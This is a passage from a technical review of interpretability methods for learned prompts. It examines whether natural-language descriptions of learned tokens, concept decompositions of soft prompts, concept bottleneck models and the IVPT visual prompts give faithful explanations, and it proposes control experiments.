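Hewitt and colleagues suspect the same of the word that produces "like". Gemma described its answers as focusing on single, isolated elements, which again resembles the starting word, while using "like" in almost every clause. Gemini combined the two in a summary that begins by requiring a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and mentions filler words only later. With this summary as the instruction, "like" made up 3.1% of Gemma's words, compared with 9.3% for the learned word.

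Gemma did better with wrong answers, describing them as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", which nobody could infer from the word "single". But two of its 12 replies were promises to be friendly, helpful, clear and concise.

Researchers could test how much the self-descriptions contribute by giving Gemini a dozen ordinary answers that Gemma wrote with the new word and a dozen without it, then asking for an instruction that explains the difference. If that instruction also closed about 83% of the gap, the questions about meaning would have added nothing beyond what the ordinary answers show. The description could still be useful, but people could have written it themselves from those answers.

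A learned word also doesn't seem to store details well. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained one on a 35-page article about an invented landmark, the Austral Tower in Montevideo. The model's answers correctly described a prominent tower connected with Montevideo and Uruguay, but they included made-up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. If the same is true of descriptions of other learned words, their general theme is more trustworthy than their details.

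### The same score from different behaviour

Unlike the scores Ramati and colleagues used for InSPEcT, plug-in evaluation measures the model's behaviour, so a description that sounds right still fails if it doesn't change what the model does. But a high score only shows that the description is enough to produce the measured behaviour.

The description for wrong answers had the highest score of all, and it is probably false. The stronger model was instructed to write training answers that were factually wrong or fatally flawed. Gemini's description calls for a randomly selected word or a random string of characters, without complete sentences or coherent explanations. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a wrong answer like those in the training data might be "Sydney", while the description would produce something like "bicycle". The judge would rate both as incorrect, perhaps the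 second more strongly, which could explain the 127% score.

In one of its replies to the 12 questions, Gemma enthusiastically described a really big spoon as a reliable way to measure the water in a glass. The answer is silly, but it is a coherent explanation in complete sentences, which the description rules out. Someone assessing the risks of a learned prompt needs to know whether the model will produce obvious gibberish or confident falsehoods. Here, the description with the best score would lead them to expect gibberish, which is less dangerous.

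The description for refusals has a similar problem. The training answers were refusals with made-up excuses. Gemini's description specifies a rigid, procedural manner, truncated phrases and strange characters, but doesn't mention refusing or excuses. It still closed 76% of the gap.

Sastre and Rosá provide more detailed evidence that behaviour can differ even when scores are equal. They worked in the opposite direction, starting from the description. They replaced the word "hallucinations" with a new token throughout 20 paragraphs defining the term, then trained the token's embedding so that a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters would predict that text. They told the model not to generate the new token and asked it 1,000 factual questions. For comparison, they repeated the test with the definitions themselves in the prompt.

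The totals were almost the same. With the token, the model answered 17.6% of the questions correctly, made up an answer to 21.9% and gave no answer to the rest. With the definitions, the figures were 17.5% and 21.6%. But the two often disagreed on individual questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.35. Given the totals, this means the outcomes differed on about 36% of the questions. Some of this may be sensitivity to wording, since two paraphrases of one instruction would also disagree on borderline questions. Sastre and Rosá don't measure how often that happens. Still, someone comparing only the averages would have concluded that the token and its definitions were equivalent.

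Sastre and Rosá's second experiment covered more than one kind of behaviour. They trained a token on definitions of recasting, a technique in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. If a child writes "she like reading", the teacher might reply, "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy?" They tested the token on 306 sentences by Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained errors.

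| Prompt | Recast a sentence with errors | Corrected a sentence without errors | Asked a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to correct | 23% | 8% | not reported |
| Learned token | 62% | 54% | 98% |
| Full definitions | 94% | 90% | 63% |
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 70% | not reported |

The definitions made the model recast more often than the token did, but they also made it "correct" sentences that had no errors and fail to keep the conversation going. Someone who measured only how often the model recast would see the definitions as a stronger version of the token and miss these problems.

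The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. "Recasting" is the correct name for the technique, and Sastre and Rosá's definitions use it 64 times. But using the word as an instruction produced less recasting than giving no instruction, because the model mostly pointed out the errors openly. A plug-in evaluation would therefore have given the correct name a negative score. Zhang and colleagues' checking instructions for GPT-OSS may have failed for a related reason.

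Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that natural language autoencoders can reward false descriptions too. A sentence may contain enough information to rebuild the right hidden vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. Plug-in evaluation is less exposed to this problem because the description has to change the output of a model that reads it as ordinary text, rather than just serve as a code between two models trained together. But "lack" and the random strings show that text can still be sufficient to change the output without being a true description.

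A model can respond the same way to two prompts but process them differently, as Melamed and colleagues found with evil twins. Nobody seems to have compared how a model processes a learned word with how it processes the word's description.

Some evidence already suggests that a learned word is tied to the sentence it was trained in. Five of Gemma's learned words averaged 101% with the original request, "Give me a ... answer", but 75% when the researchers phrased the request in other ways, and 52% when they asked for two learned words at once. Training with 16 different phrasings, some of them negated, raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. Park and colleagues saw the same weakness on Mistral, where their child-friendly word closed 69% of the gap alone and 23% when combined with the word for short answers. An English description might lose less when someone rephrases the request. If so,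 a description that matched the learned word perfectly under the original wording would no longer match it under a new one.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) addresses part of this by training its new word in several forms of question about a trait, not only in requests for a certain kind of answer. It also compares the trained word with a random embedding of similar length. Hewitt and colleagues' evaluation could use a similar control for its descriptions, such as the scores of a few dozen unrelated adjectives in the same sentence.

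### A concept without a name

Hewitt and colleagues evaluated descriptions only of concepts they could already state in one line. They also trained words for five harder concepts, such as references to islands or to payments and salaries, from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. These words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 on a scale from 0 to 2, close to the scores of the full written descriptions. But for these concepts the researchers tested only how well the words steer Gemma, not how Gemma would describe them.

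The concept closest to new knowledge is one they call "likely", which covers answers that Gemini considers more probable than a reference answer. Nobody can say in advance what such answers have in common, so people would learn something new about Gemini's preferences from a correct description. With the learned word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers met the criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Again, the researchers report no description of the word.

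Their figures show how a plug-in evaluation of such a description could go wrong. They had also trained a word for short answers, and when they asked only for a short answer, 72% of the results were also "likely". That is slightly above the score of the learned word for "likely" itself, so "short" would have passed as a complete explanation of "likely".

Brevity isn't the complete explanation, as the researchers found when they combined the words. When they asked for an answer with many numbers in it, 10% of the results were "likely" and 5% were short. When they asked for one that was both numerical and "likely", 24% were "likely" and 4% were short. The learned word for "likely" must therefore convey something other than brevity, but what that is remains unknown.

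## Splitting a soft prompt into named concepts

A learned prompt may combine several ideas, as the word for "likely" answers combined brevity with something still unidentified. Chen, Li and He (2024) try to separate such ideas in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*. Their method, concept decomposition, rewrites each vector of a soft prompt as a weighted sum of vectors that each have a readable name. The weights are meant to show how much each named concept contributes.

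In an earlier version of the idea, *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?* (Ju, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used single words, writing each prompt vector as a weighted sum of word embeddings. The words with the largest weights for the three vectors of one film-review prompt were "something", "quality" and "involving". Chen and colleagues object that such lists are fragments mixed with noise, so they use whole phrases such as "Profiles of athletes and their journeys to success".

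### How the method works

In the film-review experiments, the input is a review, the words "The feeling of the review is", one or more learned vectors, and a blank for the model to fill. The method explains only the vectors. It has four steps:

1. Ask GPT-4o to describe each class, with requests such as "describe what a positive review looks like", and delete any class names from its answers.
2. Select a few of these descriptions for each class. A greedy search adds one at a time, using a score that rewards descriptions that resemble the training texts of one class more than the others and that together cover the range of candidates.
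3. Feed each selected description to a text encoder to get a starting vector. These vectors are the columns of a matrix $C$. A second matrix, $Q$, holds the weights, and the rewritten prompt is the product $CQ$.
4. Train both $C$ and $Q$ by gradient descent.

With $P$ for the original soft prompt, the loss in the last step is equivalent to

$$L = \mu\, D_{KL}\big(M(P + x)\,\|\,M(CQ + x)\big) - \log M(y \mid CQ + x)$$

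The first term penalises the rewritten prompt for changing the model's answer probabilities from those it gives with the original. The second rewards correct answers, regardless of what the original prompt would have produced. To explain an answer, Chen and colleagues add up each concept's weights over all the prompt vectors and show the three concepts with the highest totals for the class in question.

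They tested the method on BERT-Large and GPT-2 Medium, which have about 340 million parameters each. The main results match their runs with ten concepts per class, which makes 20 concepts for the two collections of film reviews and 40 for the news stories. These are the accuracies with one learned vector and all the training data:

| Dataset | BERT, soft prompt | BERT, concepts | BERT, 1,500 words | GPT-2, soft prompt | GPT-2, concepts |
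|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 91.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

The column for 1,500 words shows results for Chen and colleagues' own version of the word-based method. The worst result with full data came from GPT-2 with two vectors, whose accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.6% to 84.0%.

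Matching accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts explain the soft prompt, because the second term of the loss trains the rewritten prompt on the task directly. In some runs the rewritten prompt was more accurate than the original. With five vectors and the 16-shot training set, BERT got 64.6% of the SST-2 reviews right with the soft prompt and 77.3% with the concepts, so the two must have led to different answers on at least 12.7% of the reviews. A faithful copy would have repeated the original's mistakes. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the answers agree.

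The method seems to have no direct successor. Kongsomjit and colleagues translate the whole prompt into text rather than splitting it into concepts. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) studies the geometric structure of soft prompts but still describes them as lacking explicit semantics.

### What the proof establishes

Chen and colleagues support the method with a lemma stating that, for any soft prompt $P$ and any error $\epsilon > 0$, there are matrices $C$ and $Q$ with $\lVert CQ - P\rVert_F^2 \le \epsilon$. They take this to ensure that every soft prompt has corresponding concepts.

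The proof shows that the error is a convex function of $C$, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. But the global minimum can still be above zero, as with $x^2 + 1$, which is convex and never falls below 1. The lemma is false when there are too few concepts. For example, if a prompt consists of the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and there is only one concept vector, both prompt vectors would have to be multiples of it, which is impossible.

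The lemma is trivially true when there are at least as many concepts as prompt vectors, as in all of these experiments. Each prompt vector can be used as its own concept with a weight of 1, which makes the error exactly zero. Nothing in the lemma connects the columns of $C$ to the meaning of any phrase, so we could name the first column "Live coverage of sporting events" or "Recipes for soup" and the algebra would be the same.

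The training procedure leaves nearly as much freedom. Each column starts from a real phrase, but no term in the loss keeps it near that starting point. Chen and colleagues don't check whether a trained column still relates to its phrase. Even the starting point is doubtful, since an encoder's vector for a sentence needn't act like that sentence when used as an input embedding.

Their figures for different numbers of concepts also suggest that accuracy reflects how well the training went. For BERT with two vectors on SST-2, averaged over five training set sizes, accuracy was 69.1% with one concept per class, 74.5% with ten and 53.9% with twenty. One concept per class is enough to reproduce two prompt vectors exactly, and adding concepts can never make the best possible fit worse. So the optimiser probably failed to find the good solutions that the lemma shows exist.

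### One vector, two explanations

Suppose a soft prompt is the single vector (2, 2), and an analyst has two concept vectors, "positive" at (1, 0) and "film" at (0, 1). Then

$$(2,2) = 2\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,1)$$

and the prompt appears to be about positive films. A second analyst has "long" at (1, 1) and "formal" at (1, −1):

$$(2,2) = 2\,(1,1) + 0\,(1,-1)$$

Now the prompt appears to be about length, not formality. Both sums equal (2, 2) exactly, so the frozen model receives the same input and has the same accuracy in either case, and no measure of fit can distinguish the two explanations.

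The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. For every invertible matrix $R$,

$$CQ = (CR)(R^{-1}Q)$$

so one decomposition immediately gives infinitely many others. The simplest case affects the ranking that Chen and colleagues show to users. If we make a concept vector ten times longer and divide its weights by ten, the prompt doesn't change, but the concept may drop out of the top three.

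Fixing the concept vectors in advance removes some of this freedom. An embedding in BERT-Large has 1,024 dimensions, and the weighted sums of 20 fixed vectors span a subspace of at most 20 dimensions. A vector pointing in a random direction would have only about 2% of its squared length in that subspace. It would therefore be surprising if a soft prompt lay almost entirely within it, but not if the concept vectors could change.

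Ju and colleagues do keep their word embeddings fixed, but the base version of BERT has 30,522 tokens and embeddings of only 768 numbers. As they point out, the equation therefore almost always has infinitely many solutions. They narrow the choice by using at most 1,500 words that are frequent in the dataset, forbidding negative weights and preferring small ones. They also prefer words that, used alone as the prompt, make the model answer as it does with the soft prompt.

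Ju and colleagues tested the method on prompts made of three real words each, so the right explanation was known. The vector for "cat", for example, should be explained by "cat" with all of the weight. The method did reasonably well for some words, giving "What" 41% of the weight in one prompt and "feeling" 23% in another, but it gave "cat" only 1.3%. They explain that "cat" doesn't help to classify film reviews, so the method's preference for useful words didn't favor it. A method with this preference will tend to leave out the parts of a prompt that seem irrelevant to the task, which are the parts an inspector looking for a hidden shortcut would want to see.

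A related experiment with fixed concepts had different problems. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) tried to split steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, into the features of a sparse autoencoder. It found the results misleading, partly because the vectors lay outside the range of inputs that the autoencoder was built for, as the "Be concise" soft prompt did on Gemma. The autoencoder also allows no negative weights, so it can't represent a vector that works partly by pushing away from a feature. The word-based method doesn't allow negative weights either.

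### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Chen and colleagues took inspiration from concept bottleneck models, which classify in two steps. The first part of the model scores the input on each concept in a list, such as "yellow belly" and "black crown" for a bird. The second part picks the class from those scores alone. In principle, people can then see the reasons for a decision in the scores.

The difficulty is information leakage, where a score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The leakage goes unnoticed because it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

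Leakage can go so far that the names become irrelevant. Say a network describes an image with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the "concept" scores are arbitrary mixtures of them, $u = a + b$ and $v = a - 2b$. Then $a = (2u + v)/3$ and $b = (u - v)/3$, so the second part of the model can recover everything the network knew, even if we call $u$ "yellow belly". Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ works on $d$ numbers, and we replace those numbers with $k$ random mixtures, the expected squared error of the best replacement is at most

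$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

for $k < d$, and zero from $k = d$ onwards. ($\lambda_{\max}$ measures how widely the original numbers vary.)

Experiments support this. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared named concepts with equally many random ones on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and the named ones did only marginally better. They then used synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, where they knew which concepts were present, so they could replace the trained second part of each model with the true rule for determining the class from shape, colour and texture. If the score for "striped" measures whether the object is striped, the true rule should work as well as the trained one.

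| How the model learned its concepts | Accuracy with the trained second part | Accuracy with the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on images from the task | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels on images of a very different kind | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from an automatic object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. Srivastava and colleagues designed the method in the last row to make concepts more faithful. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because the detector was trained on photographs and struggled with shapes on a white background. Still, the problem did not show up in the usual accuracy figure. The first row shows that named scores can measure the concepts they are named after.

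Different lists of concepts can also work equally well, much like the two explanations of (2, 2). *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) had a language model write a second list of concepts for a large image classifier. Accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% with the first list, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could differ considerably.

A lack of leakage also does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs for leakage, and one scored almost zero because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

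Concept decomposition of a soft prompt gives a less trustworthy explanation than any of these models. A bottleneck model passes separate concept scores to its second part, but the frozen language model receives only the product $CQ$, not the concepts or their weights. There is therefore no bottleneck for information to leak through.

### The case for a short list

Chen and colleagues could reply that their explanations are much more constrained than the algebra suggests, because they use 20 or 40 concepts instead of 1,500 words with little change in accuracy, and they select the concepts for their power to tell the classes apart. Srivastava and colleagues' theorem partly supports this. With 20 random concepts and 1,024 dimensions, the error bound drops by only 2%, so the theorem no longer guarantees that meaningless concepts will do well. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend comparing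 bottleneck models at the same small number of concepts per decision. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) likewise found that using fewer concepts generally lowers the accuracy of random ones, although it warns that this can't strictly prevent misuse.

But the theorem is about fixed mixtures, and Chen and colleagues train theirs. They do not report the obvious control, which is to run the method again with 20 phrases about gardening. If accuracy is again about 91%, the content of the original phrases did not cause it. Freezing $C$ and training only the weights would be better still. *Continuous Prompt Generation from Linear Combination of Discrete Prompt Embeddings* (2023) shows a way to begin, by building the soft prompt from embeddings of hand-written prompts.

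Selecting concepts that separate the classes doesn't help either, because the selection doesn't use the soft prompt. GPT-4o writes the candidates from the class names, and the search compares them with the training texts. A soft prompt that recognises sports stories by the word "Saturday" would get the same candidates as any other soft prompt for the task, so "Saturday" could appear in the explanation only if GPT-4o happened to include it.

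In one published example, the top concepts for a story about Michael Phelps winning a gold medal are live sports coverage, match statistics and profiles of athletes. Anyone who knew only that the model had answered "sports" could have written them. In another, the top concept for a story about oil prices is news of mergers and acquisitions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the prompt was using a shortcut there, but a poor explanation would look the same. To investigate, they swapped in concepts from the wrong class and measured how similar the explanation was to the input text. This measurement doesn't involve the model's answer.

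They also report that, in seven of nine settings, their concept weights correlate better with those of a simple reference model than the weights from three rival methods do. These figures need checking, because the correlations for GPT-2 are identical to three decimals on all three datasets, and those for BERT are identical on IMDB and AGNews. Film reviews and news stories are unlikely to produce identical correlations by chance, so some of the entries are probably copying errors.

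### What would favour one decomposition

The two explanations of (2, 2) predict different effects from changing one weight. Suppose the model's verdict depends on the first number and its tendency to write about films depends on the second. Lowering the weight of "positive" from 2 to 1 gives (1, 2), which changes only the verdict. Raising the weight of "formal" from 0 to 1 gives (3, 1), which changes both the verdict and the tendency to write about films. In that case, the model treats "positive" and "film" separately, so the first analyst is right.

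If the length of the model's answers depends on the sum of the two numbers, the second analyst's explanation is better. The sum is 4 for both (2, 2) and (3, 1), so changing "formal" doesn't affect the length, while lowering either "positive" or "film" shortens the answers. Both analysts describe the same vector, so we can only tell their explanations apart by changing the vector and observing how the model responds.

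Ju and colleagues came closest to such a test. Their explanation of the film-review prompt included words like "taste", so they suspected that the prompt made the model react to praise or blame of anything. They added "The food tastes delicious." to negative reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable." to positive ones. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 52.3% for the prompt trained on 100 examples per class, and from 86.9% to 2.5% for the one trained on all the data. So the model does react to irrelevant opinions. But the word list may not have been needed to discover this, because a sentence about lovely or dreadful weather, with none of the listed words in it, might have lowered accuracy just as much.

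For the news prompt, we could lower the weight of "Profiles of athletes and their journeys to success" and compare how the model classifies athlete profiles and match reports. If the name is right, the model should start to misclassify the profiles well before it misclassifies the reports, and an equally large change to the prompt in an unrelated direction should not have that effect.

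## Visual prompts built from image regions

Chen and colleagues took a trained soft prompt and searched for concepts that add up to it. Interpretable Visual Prompt Tuning (IVPT), a method from Wang and colleagues, avoids that search by computing each prompt from a region of the image, so the region can serve as the explanation.

An ordinary visual prompt, like those of Jia and colleagues, is a fixed set of vectors that the model receives with every picture. An IVPT prompt is instead an average of patch vectors from the picture the model is classifying, so it differs between a picture of a wren and one of a tern. The optimiser mainly learns concept prototypes, vectors that determine which patches go into which average. IVPT can therefore replace ordinary visual prompts, but it can't explain one that is already trained.

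### From patches to a class score

In the main experiments, the model divides each image into a grid of 37 by 37 patches and updates every patch's vector at every layer. IVPT adds prompts at the last four layers, using 17, 14, 11 and 8 prototypes in order. One prototype at each of these layers represents the background.

At a given layer, let $e_j$ be the vector of patch $j$ and $q_k$ the vector of prototype $k$. IVPT first calculates how well each patch matches each prototype:

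$$a_{kj} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert e_j - q_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_l \exp(-\lVert e_j - q_l\rVert^2)} + b_{kj}$$

The fraction is close to 1 when the patch lies much nearer to prototype $k$ than to any other. The spatial bias $b_{kj}$ is a learned number for prototype $k$ at grid position $j$, and it is the same for every picture.

Each patch then goes to the prototype with the highest weight. So $r_{kj}$ equals $a_{kj}$ for the winning prototype and zero for all the others. The patches that go to prototype $k$ form its region, and their weighted average is the prompt:

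$$p_k = \frac{\sum_j r_{kj}\, e_j}{\sum_j r_{kj}}$$

Suppose there are two prototypes and no spatial bias. One patch has squared distances of 1 and 2 from them, so its weight for the first prototype is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-2})$, or 0.73. Another patch has squared distances of 0.5 and 3, so its weight for the first prototype is 0.92. Both patches go to the first prototype and contribute 44% and 56% of its prompt.

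The spatial bias can change such assignments. A patch with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 for two prototypes is assigned to the second. A bias of 0.2 towards the first prototype at that position raises 0.45 to 0.65, so the patch is assigned to the first instead, although its content hasn't changed. A "wing" region may therefore partly reflect where wings usually appear in photographs. The bias maps contain more learned numbers (68,450) than the 50 prototypes do (38,400).

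IVPT then merges the fine prompts into four coarse ones. A small trained layer assigns each fine prompt to one of four groups or to the background. IVPT averages the prompts in each group and passes the result through another small network. For example, the prompts for a beak, an eye and a crown might become one prompt for the head. The four coarse prompts then enter the model alongside the patches.

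After the last layer, four coarse prototypes divide the picture in the same way and produce four final vectors, $p_1^N$ to $p_4^N$. The classification head $h$ gives each of them a score for every class $c$, and the class score is the average:

$$\mathrm{score}_c = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} h_c(p_k^N)$$

If the four vectors score 6, 2, 1 and −1 for "cactus wren", the class score is 2. Wang and colleagues use this formula to derive the importance scores they show to users. In one picture of a cactus wren, the most important concept scores 0.43. In a picture of a Forster's tern, a different concept scores highest, at 0.37.

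A region's high score for the winning class may explain little about why that class won. If the wing region scores 6 for "cactus wren" and also 6 for "house sparrow", it didn't help the model choose between them. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) correct for this in their own classifier by subtracting each region's average score for the three runner-up classes from its score for the winning class. The same subtraction would work for IVPT.

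Besides rewarding correct answers, IVPT's training adds loss terms from *PDiscoFormer* (2024), a method that finds the parts of objects without part labels. These terms reward regions that are distinct and connected and that move with the image when it is shifted, rotated or enlarged. Another term rewards a background region that reaches the edge of the image. The resulting maps are tidy and look like bird anatomy, but the loss terms directly reward tidy maps, so their tidiness isn't evidence that the classifier needed separate parts to tell the species apart.

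### Scoring where a prototype points

Wang and colleagues measure interpretability with two scores from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022). Part-prototype networks classify a picture by comparing its regions with learned prototypes. Researchers had mostly defended these networks with a few well-chosen examples, so Huang and colleagues introduced the scores to measure interpretability quantitatively.

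Their test uses CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species in which people have marked the positions of 15 body parts, such as the breast, eye and leg. The networks never receive these marks in training. For each test picture, the researchers find the point where a prototype responds most strongly, draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around it, and list the marked parts inside the box. The list for prototype $j$ and picture $x$ is $o_j(x)$.

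A prototype is consistent if at least one body part falls inside its box in 80% or more of the pictures. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass:

$$S_{\mathrm{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\max_i a_{ij} \ge 0.8\}$$

Here $M$ is the number of prototypes, $a_{ij}$ is the share of pictures in which part $i$ lies inside the box of prototype $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 30 test pictures, a prototype is consistent if its box contains the beak in 25 of them, but not if it contains the beak in only 23.

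The stability score measures how often the list of parts stays the same after the researchers add random noise $\xi$ to the picture:

$$S_{\mathrm{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbf{1}\{o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\}$$

$I_j$ is the set of test images for prototype $j$. The two lists must match exactly, so a box that shifts slightly and still contains the beak but no longer the eye counts as unstable.

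Both scores depend on choices such as box size and the number of prototypes. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024), which uses the same scores with three prototypes per class, notes that its lead over other methods would grow with more prototypes. Wang and colleagues use ten, as Huang and colleagues did in their own evaluation.

The scores also need some adaptation for IVPT. Each of Huang and colleagues' prototypes belongs to one species and is tested only on pictures of that species, whereas IVPT's prototypes are shared by all 200 species. With ten shared prototypes, a single consistency score could only be a multiple of 10%, but the published figure is 75.3%, so Wang and colleagues probably scored each prototype separately for each species. If they did, a prototype could count as consistent even if it marked the head on wrens and the tail on terns. The score would then not test whether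 different species share the same concepts, even though Wang and colleagues present this sharing as an advantage of their method.

### Results on the bird photographs

These results are in per cent and were obtained with DinoV2-B, an image transformer with 86 million parameters. ProtoPNet was the first part-prototype network, and VPT-Deep is the version of Jia and colleagues' method that adds new learned vectors at every layer.

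| Method | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 27.6 | 57.0 | 85.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' own network | 68.6 | 71.4 | 89.9 |
| VPT-Deep | 14.6 | 39.5 | 89.1 |
| VPT-Deep with prototypes | 70.2 | 72.5 | 90.3 |
| IVPT | 75.3 | 75.9 | 90.8 |

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other image transformers. IVPT had the highest accuracy and stability on all of them, and the highest consistency on all but the smallest DinoV2. The results contradict the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. But IVPT's accuracy is half a percentage point higher than that of VPT-Deep with prototypes, or about 29 of the 5,794 test pictures, and a different random start might produce a difference that small.

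The low scores of plain VPT-Deep are hard to interpret because its prompts have no image regions of their own, so evaluators must derive regions to score them. A consistency of 14.6% may mean only that the prompts don't correspond to specific places in the image.

VPT-Deep with prototypes keeps the abstract learned vectors of VPT-Deep and adds prototypes only after the last layer, where they group the patches for classification. This raises consistency from 14.6% to 70.2%, although the learned vectors are presumably as hard to interpret as before. Over nine tenths of IVPT's lead in consistency over VPT-Deep therefore comes from a step that doesn't involve the prompts. The consistency score describes the regions used for the final answer, so a model with opaque prompts can still score well.

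Wang and colleagues calculate consistency and stability for the ten prototypes of the second-to-last layer, but the importance scores come from the four coarse concepts after the last layer, which are the ones users would look at. A user might read that "concept 0" contributed 0.43 to the answer, but the 75.3% score doesn't measure how reliably that concept points to the same part of a bird.

Wang and colleagues measure how well the layers align by combining all the fine regions that belong to one coarse concept and comparing the result with the coarse region. They divide the area that both cover by the area that at least one covers. This ratio is between 98.7% and 99.2%, depending on the layer, and they call the alignment exceptional.

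However, IVPT's loss includes a term that encourages this match by penalising the KL divergence between the combined fine regions and the coarse region. An overlap of 99% is therefore a useful check that the optimisation worked, but it doesn't show that the model reasons from beak to head to species. The overlap also measures only location. The beak region can lie inside the head region even if the later layers don't use the beak prompt.

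### What the ablations removed

Wang and colleagues also report ablations, but these vary the components of the method rather than removing parts of a picture. The researchers started from a simple version that has prototypes only at the last layer and forms each prompt from attention over the whole picture, then added the other components one by one. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
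|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version | 62.7 | 64.3 | 88.4 |
| With averages taken inside regions | 65.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 |
| With prototypes at several layers | 70.4 | 70.9 | 90.5 |
| With fine prompts merged into coarse ones | 75.3 | 75.9 | 90.8 |

Each component helped on every measure. The one-point accuracy gain in the last two rows is the best available sign that the prompts in the earlier layers affect the model at all. This gain is modest and comes from all the prompts together.

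Prompts at four layers worked better than prompts at fewer or more. With five layers, consistency fell to 66.6% and accuracy to 90.1%. Wang and colleagues explain that patch vectors in shallower layers contain fewer concepts people can recognise.

They also argue that each layer should have fewer prototypes than the one before, because deeper layers represent more abstract ideas. The evidence is mixed. With ten prototypes at each of the four layers, stability was 71.2%, clearly lower than with shrinking numbers, but consistency was slightly higher, at 75.6%. The shrinking hierarchy, which goes from feather to wing to bird, is the part of IVPT that sounds most like human reasoning, but these figures suggest that it mainly makes the regions less sensitive to noise.

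None of these experiments removes a concept from a trained classifier. They indicate which design scores better, but not whether a given classifier relied on the wing in a given picture.

### What the participants judged

Wang and colleagues first asked 20 people to describe, in their own words, what they saw in 100 regions that prototypes had selected from the bird photographs. The descriptions matched what the paper calls "prototype intentions" 97.5% of the time.

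A prototype starts as a random vector, and no one assigns it a part such as the beak. The "intention" it is said to match must therefore be a name that somebody gave it after seeing which regions it selects. The 97.5% then measures how well two groups of people agree about what a highlighted patch of a bird photograph shows, which is easy when the patch is a beak.

The figure is also much higher than the consistency of 75.3%, which may be because the two procedures differ. A participant who describes one region at a time can correctly write "wing" for one picture and "tail" for the next, and will notice that both regions came from the same prototype only by comparing the pictures.

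In the rest of the study, participants rated the hierarchy on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings were 4.7 for how well the deeper layers keep fine details, 4.8 for how well they capture larger concepts, and 4.8 for how natural the transitions between layers seemed. In one example, a red-winged blackbird, the regions progress from the curved edge of the wing to the shape of the coloured shoulder patch, an order an experienced birdwatcher might also follow.

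These plausibility ratings aren't evidence of faithfulness under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because participants saw the regions but not how the model responds when those regions change. The averages also have no baseline, such as ratings of the regions from VPT-Deep with prototypes or of a bird that an artist has cut into sensible parts, so they may simply reflect a preference for tidy anatomical diagrams.

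A small change would let the study test faithfulness. Participants could see the regions and their importance scores, then predict whether the classifier will change its answer when someone paints over the wing. Their predictions could be checked against the classifier's actual answer, and if the explanation is faithful, they should be more accurate than those of people who saw only the photograph.

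### Which links the formulas guarantee

An explanation from IVPT is a chain that runs from the pixels of the wing to the patch vectors, then to the prompt, then through the remaining layers to the final concept scores, and from there to the label "cactus wren".

Two of these links hold by construction. Before the merging step, each prompt is a weighted average of only the patch vectors in its region. IVPT's class score is the average of four concept scores, which are the same four contributions shown to the user. Both links are advantages over the concept lists of Chen and colleagues, where the frozen model received only a sum, without the individual weights.

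The other links are unproven. A merged prompt affects the answer only if the following layers respond to it, and the formulas don't guarantee that they will. Those layers are frozen, were not originally trained on such prompts, and already receive the same image through the patches. The four final vectors come from the patches, which would still be available if the model ignored every prompt. So IVPT could show a user an accurate map of where a prompt came from even if that prompt had no influence on the answer.

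The system can also learn through vectors that have no region or concept attached. During training, Wang and colleagues also adjust the class token, the position embeddings and, in DinoV2, the register tokens. The class token is an extra vector that normally collects information about the whole picture. Position embeddings mark each patch's place in the grid, and register tokens are spare vectors that give the model room for intermediate results.

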